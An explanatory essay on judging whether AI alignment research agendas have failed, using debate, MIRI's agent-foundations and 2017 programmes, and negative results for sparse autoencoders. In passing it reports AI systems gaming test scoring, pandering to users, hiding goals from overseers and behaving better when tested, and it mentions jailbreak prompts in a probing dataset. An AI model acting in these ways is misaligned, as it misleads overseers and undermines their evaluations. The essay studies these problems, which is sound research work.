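# When an Alignment Research Agenda Should Count as Failed

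## What an alignment research agenda is

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, though definitions of alignment vary. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that much current research defines it as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That definition concerns only behaviour, because scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. On either definition, the difficulty begins when developers train a neural network on data and feedback, because the training can reward something close to, but not quite, what they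 wanted. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. Casper and colleagues describe an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work to pass the tests without solving the problems.

Most alignment researchers work within an agenda, a multi-year programme that pursues one idea of how to achieve alignment. There are dozens of agendas, some based on conflicting assumptions, and people and money are limited. Researchers and their funders therefore have to decide, with incomplete evidence, whether an agenda has failed and whether to stop work on it.

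### Problem, agenda, method and project

One alignment problem is that an AI system could pursue a different goal while giving answers that look right to the people who oversee it, and reading the answers might not reveal this. The problem exists regardless of who works on it. Mechanistic interpretability is one agenda that addresses it, based on the idea that people could check an AI system by working out the computations inside it. A method is a technique that researchers use within an agenda, such as the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. A project is a single piece of work lasting weeks or months. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one that trained some sparse autoencoders on general text and others on text in chat format, to see whether they contained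 a part that represented refusing a harmful request.

A failure at one of these levels does not have to mean failure at the larger ones. If an autoencoder has no part for refusal, researchers can change the training data. If sparse autoencoders prove to be the wrong tool, researchers in mechanistic interpretability can switch to another, as they did after earlier attempts to interpret single neurons. If the whole agenda ended, people could still work on the problem of deception in other ways, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

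Real agendas are less clearly defined than this example suggests. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, sorted the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its reviewers counted work as an agenda if it had similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They considered Anthropic's work on circuits, the interacting components inside a network, a very coherent agenda. They put "iterative alignment", in which developers repeatedly adjust a model by looking at its outputs, at the other extreme. It has no leader, and they estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on it. The reviewers also split and merged many entries as they sorted the work.

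An alignment research agenda is a line of research that lasts years and contains many projects, united by one idea of how to achieve alignment. Defining an agenda by this central idea makes it harder for supporters to redefine a disappointing agenda as whatever part of it still works, and for critics to define it so narrowly that one bad result counts as failure.

Each agenda also needs a theory of change, the chain of steps by which its results are supposed to make AI systems safer. Arb Research gives one for most of its entries. For sparse autoencoders and their relatives it has two steps: obtain a principled decomposition of a language model's activity into basic components, then identify deception and other misbehaviour. Written out in full, the chain is longer:

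- the components exist in the form that the method assumes;
- the autoencoder finds the ones that matter for deception;
- researchers label them correctly;
- the labels still hold in situations that nobody tested;
- the developer acts when the alarm goes off.

If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, but because every step has to hold, people can do good science on the early steps of an agenda that never makes anything safer.

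### Three agendas

Mechanistic interpretability aims to understand how neural networks work. Sharkey and colleagues define this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Researchers mainly pursue this by reverse engineering, in which they break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Finding the right parts is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons as long as each concept is active only rarely.

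A small invented example shows the difficulty and how a sparse autoencoder addresses it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, each as a direction: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. The first neuron's value is −0.5 for both French and legal text, so nobody can tell them apart from that neuron alone. The autoencoder's encoder turns the two neuron values into a longer list of numbers, called latents (three here), and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original values from that list. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few latents active. If it succeeds, each latent matches one direction, and the pair (−0.5, 0.87) activates the French latent and leaves the other two at zero. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a latent and names the latent.

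The scheme depends on the concepts rarely occurring together. A French legal text would give the sum (−1, 0), from which this encoder would recover French and law at half strength. A French legal text about cats would give (0, 0), from which it would recover none of the three concepts. Real lists have far more than three latents, and one that researchers applied to the language model GPT-4 had 16 million.

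The second agenda, debate, is about supervising systems whose answers people cannot check themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without considering everything that could be said about either place. The agenda depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, agents that train against each other should learn that honesty is the winning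 strategy.

An example from mathematics shows why a weak judge might be enough. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which the judge can test. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about 1,000 rounds. Irving and colleagues prove a general version: with perfect play and a judge limited to quick calculations, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, meaning any question a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. They present this as an analogy, since human judges and trained networks are not ideal players. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises two doubts about applying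 it to people. The central claim might fail for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and human judges might go wrong when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Agent foundations, the third agenda, is theoretical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, set it out in 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each problem area, on subjects such as decision theory and reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts. The idea behind them is that nobody could justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system without a formal account of what it means to reason well and pursue the right goals. Soares and Fallenstein compare the task with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through a tree of moves. No machine could search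 the full tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts. A typical small problem in agent foundations is the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent's preferences so that it shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press.

### Why failure is hard to see

The AI systems that most concern alignment researchers do not exist yet. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, called the field "inherently speculative" for this reason, and observed that research groups differ in how closely they expect future systems to resemble present ones. A bad result on a current model will therefore seem like a warning about the agenda to someone who expects a close resemblance, but someone who expects quite different designs can set it aside. Theoretical work may have no experiment to fail.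 Soares and Fallenstein held that theorists could already study what problem an aligned system should solve, but that understanding why a practical system would solve it "must wait for the development of practical smarter-than-human systems". They accepted the risk that early work would prove irrelevant.

Since then, the systems researchers can study have become more like the ones they worry about. Casper and colleagues report that AI systems' capabilities and behaviours that could undermine human control are now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. This gives researchers real cases to work on, but it also makes test results less reliable. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, which can make an unsuccessful safety method look successful.

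Researchers also lack an agreed measure of success. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that "alignment" refers to three ideals. Under the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its users or developers want. Under the second, it should not create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. The third, which they call takeover avoidance, is chiefly about powerful future systems, which should not steer the world towards bad outcomes. These ideals can conflict. A technique that stops a model from making up facts is clearly progress under the first, but someone who worries about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent and so potentially better at deceiving its overseers.

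People could also agree on the measurements and still disagree about what they imply. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications, but judges the improvement too small given the higher stakes of greater capability. An optimist could accept the same trend and conclude that the improvement is large enough. The measurements are also flawed. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks on which models already outperform the expert graders.

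Finally, the work may have a deadline, after which an agenda's results would come too late to affect how developers build powerful AI. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that developers might build powerful systems long before anyone had the tools to use them safely. According to Casper and colleagues, capabilities, deployment and revenues are now rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. Nobody knows when the deadline is, but whether an agenda fails can depend on it. An agenda that needs ten more years will fail if the deadline is five years away but may succeed if it is twenty years away. Uncertainty about the evidence is a reason to wait for more of it, but a deadline makes waiting riskier.

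### Who has to judge

Individual researchers, teams, funders and the field as a whole all judge an agenda. Individual researchers do so when deciding what to work on next. They know the results firsthand, including unpublished failures, but may also have spent years building skills and a reputation that would lose value if the agenda were judged a failure.

A team decides how to divide its people, and it can hedge by pursuing more than one agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that when MIRI announced a second agenda, on the alignment of machine-learning systems, it planned to split its time about equally between the new agenda and the old one. Funders, such as the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or the British government's AI Security Institute, can compare many agendas, but they usually know each one less well than the applicants do and have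 to rely partly on what the applicants tell them.

No one decides for the field. Its judgement is the sum of what its members do, and can reasonably differ from any one member's. Krakovna thought MIRI's controversial research was quite useful to the field because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. That is a reason for somebody to do the work, but it doesn't oblige any particular person to do it. The nearest thing to a collective record is a catalogue like Arb Research's, whose reviewers move agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the list and put inactive ones in a section called the "Graveyard". An entry there shows that people stopped working on the agenda, but they may have stopped because the idea was wrong, because the money ran out or because they found something they liked better.

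## What it can mean for an agenda to fail

People who call an agenda a failure can mean at least six things. Someone may have refuted its central claim. The work may have stalled. A simpler method may do the same job better. Developers may have stopped building the kind of AI system its researchers had in mind. The agenda may work, but too late. Or the people running it may have done so badly. An agenda can fail in more than one of these ways at once, and each calls for different evidence. Some are good reasons to stop work, while others are reasons to change the team or the task.

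### Six senses of failure

A proof or an experiment refutes an agenda's central claim if it contradicts the claim under the conditions in which the agenda would have to work. The debate agenda came close to being refuted in this way in 2020. Its supporters had hoped that two debaters could show whether a very long argument was sound by examining only a small part of it. Beth Barnes of OpenAI, quoted in MIRI's newsletter, described an obstacle to this called the obfuscated arguments problem. In the prime-counting game, Bob can always point to the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong, because he can count for himself. But if Alice gives an argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong without knowing where the error is. If he then has to pick a half at random in each of ten rounds, he will reach the false step in only one debate out of 1,024.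 If 300 of the steps were false, he would reach one of them in about 29% of debates.

Barnes concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. This narrowed the original claim, but researchers could still look for questions whose arguments meet one of these conditions. A refutation is a reason to stop only if no narrower claim would be enough for the agenda's theory of change.

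An agenda has stalled if people keep working on it but the results they predicted do not arrive. Showing this requires comparing what the researchers expected by a certain date with what they obtained. A stall is weak evidence against the idea itself, because an idea can be right long before anyone has the tools to develop it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the example of Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus by intuition many centuries before mathematicians turned it into something they could teach. An observer who waited a hundred years for further progress would have been wrong to call the idea false, but could reasonably have worked on something else.

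A simpler method can make an agenda unnecessary even if the agenda's science is sound. Researchers can test for this by fairly comparing the agenda's method with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same task. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025 partly because of such a comparison. If a method loses to the baseline, that is a reason to stop using it for that task. Supporters may reply that the agenda is also for tasks the baseline cannot do, such as finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. They then have to show that their method can do those tasks.

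Agendas also rest on guesses about how developers will build powerful AI. It is roughly known what the leading developers build now, but people disagree about how much a given result depends on the design. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), a critic argued that MIRI had formed its views before the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and had never properly revised them. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the design had never been crucial, because the difficulty comes from a system's power and the problem of pinning down its goals. This dispute was about MIRI's warnings, but researchers can also check whether the assumptions behind each of an agenda's results hold for today's systems. If they do not, there is little reason to continue unless developers might return to the older design or the agenda aims to change what they build.

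A sound agenda that is making progress can still produce results too late. MIRI (2024) announced in June 2024 that its Agent Foundations team would leave. Nate Soares, then a senior leader at MIRI, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". This judgment depends on estimates of how much time the work needs and how much is left, so a later deadline can reverse it. One reader of the announcement found the decision surprising because MIRI was by then campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, and the benefit of a halt would be more time for this sort of research. Lateness is a reason to stop if a partial result would be useless and nobody can speed up the work or delay the deadline.

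An attempt at an agenda can fail because it was badly executed, even if the idea behind it could work. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to try to solve the alignment problem in four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. According to MIRI, Leike said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and named eight more people who had left the company. None of this is evidence about whether the team's ideas would have worked, and another group could try them with more computing power. However, supporters of a hopeless idea can always claim that nobody has tried it properly. The claim deserves weight if they can name what was missing and predict what would change if a team had it.

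### MIRI's 2017 research directions

MIRI's largest programme of the late 2010s is a useful test of these distinctions because its leaders announced that it had failed. MIRI began to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations (MIRI 2017). Its leaders were worried about gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps. A developer who uses it chooses what to reward but does not design the goals the system ends up with. In the *2018 Update*, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use birth control.

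MIRI therefore looked for entirely new foundations for optimisation. It wanted a way to build capable systems that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and possible to align from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could make transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. Other experiments studied deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into computer environments. Much of the work was building software to test the researchers' intuitions, often in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

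Even if MIRI's research succeeded, it risked becoming irrelevant to the systems that people actually built. MIRI was not trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency, so developers would have had no commercial reason to switch to its methods. Soares hoped that MIRI could clear up enough confusion to pass its understanding on to whoever needed it before they built powerful AI. He accepted that if deep learning was already close to producing powerful AI, most of the benefit would have to come from applying the work directly to deep learning.

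Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways a student today can avoid, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. He admitted that for the time being people would have to judge such progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

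The next year's reports were positive. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published in May, called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". In December, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, and it planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected, but he had a sense of "steady progress" because he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but expected some before too long.

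It is hard to see what could have contradicted this report. Researchers can feel less confused every week and still be no nearer to a new way of building AI, and Soares gave no date by which the exciting results should appear. He also pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. That is true of much good theoretical work, but it means an outsider would have seen the same thing whether the programme was succeeding or failing.

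Twelve months later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed". He explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the reason was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. The programme had stalled, and they judged that it would probably be too late. Soares still had some hope in the theory and did not claim that anyone had refuted it. No better method had replaced it either, since MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals.

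A change in working conditions may have hastened MIRI's shift away from its 2017 research directions. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed its Berkeley office, many of its researchers moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in groups. MIRI reported that this shortened feedback cycles and led to more experiments on the questions that mattered most to its decisions. It described the shift as the biggest resulting change of course. If so, MIRI might have made this decision sooner if it had run such experiments from the beginning.

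Some staff then left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others explored different ideas. MIRI considered supporting a wider range of approaches or committing to an entirely new one. According to MIRI, its yearly spending peaked in 2020 and reached a low in 2022, after it had scaled back. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) then confirmed that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and that its top priority was now public communication and policy, although it continued to support some technical research.

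By December 2025, MIRI was doing only what it called a "small amount" of that research, and had one team for communications and another for governance. It raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought that month. Two more large donations followed, including one of $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). In June 2026, MIRI described its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and the need for a global halt (*Announcing*, 2026). MIRI has recovered financially, but its mission is very different from the one its donors supported in 2019.

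The 2020 verdict did not apply to agent foundations, which MIRI had pursued in parallel throughout. That year its researchers published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They also published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. The agent foundations researchers stayed at MIRI for more than three years after the other programme failed, and some carried on after the team left. Demski (2024) wrote in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, that he was returning to his research despite having no job or grant.

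### Why the cause matters

Soares could not tell whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Anyone reviving the work would need to know which. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a new team could keep the theory and change the people, the tools or the choice of experiments. If the domain was too difficult, a new team would also struggle unless it had much more time or help. If the theory was flawed, a more skilful attempt would also fail, only sooner.

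Knowing why an agenda failed can greatly change the estimated chance that a new attempt would succeed. To use invented numbers, suppose that the three causes are equally likely, and that a new attempt would have a 30% chance of success if the cause was execution, 6% if it was the difficulty of the domain, and none if it was the theory. A funder who doesn't know the cause should put the chance of success at 12%, the average of the three. If an examination of the old work showed that execution alone was to blame, the estimate would rise to 30%. If it ruled out execution and left the other two causes equally likely, the estimate would fall to 3%. A few months spent studying the old code and notes could therefore help the funder decide whether several more years of work are justified.

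Outsiders could not do such a study, because MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private by default. Soares gave several reasons in the *2018 Update*. Insights about alignment might also help developers build more powerful AI, and researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody would share their ideas. Explaining half-formed thoughts to others also took time away from research. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback from outside and more difficulty for donors in judging whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) later reported that some donors said they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

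The 2020 statement has the same weakness, because it describes no experiment, theorem or failed test from the programme. MIRI's leaders had little to gain by announcing a failure, so it is easy to believe that they had lost hope. But this does not show that they were right to lose it, or which of the three causes was responsible. Outsiders cannot check either the hopeful report from 2019 or the pessimistic one from 2020, both written by the same person.

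Five years later the question came up again in the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, when a reader asked for a list of MIRI's past outputs and budgets. Sabien, giving his own opinion, replied that a large research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so he may not have meant exactly the programme that began in 2017. A bet can be good and still lose, but whether this one was good depends on how likely success seemed at the time and what else the same people could have done. Sabien thought MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances had been fairly accurate, which others could test if the estimates were published alongside the projects' outcomes.

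### Failed, over-staffed or wrong for one researcher

Soares defined the project's failure by whether he and Yudkowsky would put their own main efforts into it. Someone with different skills could have agreed with everything he wrote and kept working on the project, as a few of their colleagues did. "This agenda has failed", "too many people work on it" and "I should leave it" are separate judgements, although a disappointed researcher may express any of them by saying the agenda is dead.

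An agenda can have too many people even when it is going well. Suppose 100 researchers produce 20 useful results a year, and 50 of them would have produced 18. The other 50 add only two, so they should move if they could produce ten equally useful results elsewhere. Evidence of overcrowding, such as several teams publishing nearly the same result, is about how little the most recent researchers add. It is not a reason for everyone to leave the agenda.

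Whether someone should leave an agenda depends on their own skills and prospects. In 2020 some of MIRI's staff left because it was moving away from the research that suited them. A programmer hired to write Haskell might have had excellent prospects in another field and poor ones in whatever MIRI did next, and her departure would be weak evidence about the theory.

Agent foundations in 2024 shows how people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose everyone agreed, given its slow progress and the rapid progress of AI, that it had a 2% chance of producing what was needed in time. A researcher who was equally good at policy work, and thought policy work was more likely to help, should leave. A funder with $50 million to give each year could still spend $500,000 on the agenda, enough to keep a few people who understand it working on it. Their work might be worth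 continuing for the field's sake even if no other funder would support it, in case the more popular agendas all fail for a shared reason.

The actual reactions were similar. MIRI's leaders withdrew their support. In the discussion of MIRI's announcement, a MIRI employee said they had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, but that he considered its existence "net-positive". Another participant thought the research might be critical and wanted it to be ready for when AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, he concluded that the team would be better off in its own organisation than in one that had lost hope in its work. In *ricraz's Shortform*, ricraz, a private donor, reported becoming more sceptical about funding conferences in general, but less so about those on agent foundations. These people disagreed about who should do the work and who should pay for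 it, but hardly disagreed about how well it had gone.

### Two hard cases

If researchers prove that their agenda's goal is impossible, the agenda has failed in the most definite way. The research has still gone well, because nobody else needs to spend years on the same goal. If the stated aim was to find out whether the goal was achievable, the proof is a success. Because the judgment depends on the stated aim, researchers need to write it down before the results come in.

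An impossibility proof should end an agenda only if researchers cannot relax its assumptions without giving up what they originally wanted. The Löbian obstacle, for example, is a consequence of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. It makes it hard for an agent that acts only on what it can prove to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. This looked like a problem for any attempt to describe an AI system that safely improves itself. MIRI treated it as a problem to solve, known as the tiling agents problem. Soares reported in the *2018 Update* that he had found a solution to the original version but had not yet published it.

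Soares found that solution while working mainly on the 2017 directions, so a failed programme produced something useful to agent foundations. This raises the question of how to judge an agenda that misses its aim but has useful by-products. The same question applies to agent foundations on a larger scale. In the 2025 discussion, Sabien called the team a "slam dunk" for its time because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. MIRI had parted with the team in 2024 because its leaders doubted that the work would produce results soon enough.

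Both judgements can be correct. Sabien assessed the influence of the team's ideas, and the leaders assessed whether those ideas would help make powerful AI safe before it arrived. If the ideas will not do that, the agenda has failed at its aim, however many people use its concepts. By-products such as these concepts can show that the money already spent was not wasted, but they justify spending more only if someone would pay for them alone. For example, a funder of philosophy or mathematics might pay for a better theory of agency without expecting it to make any AI system safer.

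## Telling progress from activity: the case of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders measured their progress with numbers that anyone could check, whereas MIRI had judged its 2017 research directions largely by whether its researchers felt less confused. The autoencoder numbers improved as new designs came out. But when some of the same researchers tested whether the autoencoders were useful, they mostly found that simpler methods did as well or better, so it was unclear whether the work had come closer to its goal.

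### What the numbers measured

Researchers compared sparse autoencoders mainly on reconstruction error, the difference between a model's internal values and the decoder's copy of them, and sparsity, the number of latents active at once. More active latents make copying easier, so a new design counted as better if it had a smaller error at the same sparsity. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team reports that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress this way. Some of its designs reduced the error, but the team did not know how small the error had to be or what a smaller error meant for what people could do with an autoencoder.

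An autoencoder can copy its input accurately without learning the right concepts. In the earlier example with two neurons, the concepts were (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. An autoencoder with latents for (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could copy all three exactly. It would represent French as half of (−1, 0) plus 0.87 of (0, 1), and no latent would stand for French. If only one latent could be active at a time, the autoencoder could not copy French or law exactly, which would reveal the mistake, but real autoencoders often have a hundred or more active at once.

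In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem can be. They invented 3,200 concepts, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated data in which about 20 were active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs on the data and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. One design recovered 43% of the concepts, but the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common concepts.

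Reconstruction alone would not have distinguished the four designs. The concepts they missed were mostly rare, and deception may well be rare in an autoencoder's training text. The invented concepts were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real networks, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

### Google DeepMind's test

Researchers cannot repeat this check on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of Nanda's team, took another approach in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a task that other people cared about, that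 it could score objectively and describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which autoencoders might have an advantage. The team later called this kind of test a proxy task, and success on one should raise researchers' confidence that they are nearing their real goal.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's language models. The baseline was a dense linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values at one layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. A sparse probe works the same way but uses only a few of an autoencoder's latents. Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to do well on prompts like those in its training data. They thought the sparse probe might do better on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts, such as danger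 or violence, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

They built the test to bring out this advantage. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text that people add to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. Another 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data. They came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful text in capitals.

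Smith and colleagues report that the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they did worse than the dense probe on the new kinds, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better. They call this shortfall distinct in their summary but small in their detailed results, where probes with five or more latents largely closed the gap.

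The team then checked whether its autoencoders were to blame. It had trained them on general text, so it fine-tuned them on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The team also trained dense probes on the decoder's reconstruction of the model's internal values. These probes lost only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but they lost 0.048 on new kinds of prompt, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoders. The reconstruction was missing information that the probes needed, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this.

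Smith and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders do not capture the concepts needed for an important task on which a method that takes little compute succeeds. They could not tell whether this was because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder failed to learn it. They stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the interpretability field had invested too much in them.

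The team said it did not think that sparse autoencoders were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs" itself. The probing results alone would not have changed its direction, but other groups had also found poor results on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on steering their behaviour, and the few successes mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. The team found it extremely hard to distinguish a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and said it might return to the work if someone made significant progress on the main flaws.

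### More tasks and better baselines

A single task could be a bad one for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. To imitate the choice a practitioner faces, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of probe for each task, picked the best on one set of data and scored it on another. They then repeated the process with sparse probes added to the candidates and compared the two scores. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

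With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, since a dense probe already does well under such conditions. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the number of training examples (to as few as two) or making one class rare, but the sparse probes still didn't improve average performance. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels or changed the kind of text, they could no longer trust their own data to pick the best probe, so they compared a sparse probe directly with a standard dense one and found no advantage for the sparse probe.

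The theory of change for sparse autoencoders requires labels to hold in situations nobody has tested, and one example illustrates the weakness of this step. A latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The label, written by another language model, did not indicate this limit.

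Kantamneni and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the baseline. Their first sparse probes used only the last word or word-fragment of each text, and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the sparse probes use the whole text raised the figure to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last fragment. When the baselines were also given a good way to use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse probes, but on one dataset and against a dense probe that combined information across the text poorly.

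Kantamneni and Engels had been through the same reversal themselves. They first published a favourable account, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, and later added a warning that their results were now substantially more negative. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to beat the baselines, which makes the negative result easier to trust.

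Their study also tested whether better autoencoders were more useful by comparing eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results have limits. The researchers tested every method at the layer where the baselines worked best. A commenter on their summary objected that this favours dense probes, which can combine many weak clues when no single latent fits the concept. The reply said this was true in principle but probably wouldn't make a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also warn that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

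### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested the field's internal measures against a baseline: how well an autoencoder would score if its training were largely prevented from finding the model's concepts. In one version, they fixed each latent's decoder direction at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed most of the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions started at random and could move only a limited distance during training.

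On the smallest Gemma 2 model, the soft-frozen version scored almost as well as the fully trained one. It explained 79% of the variation in the model's internal values, against 85%. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, which was measured by having one language model describe what activates a latent and another predict from that description which texts will activate it. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts, where a good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak.

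Calling the soft-frozen version "random" understates how much it could learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allowed up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) to lie along a newly learned direction. The fully fixed versions did worse, explaining only 58–60% of the variation. With a random decoder, the score for editing facts fell to 0.57–0.62. But on the single-latent test, a random decoder matched full training at 0.70 in one comparison, perhaps because some of its tens of thousands of latents will fit any given concept by chance.

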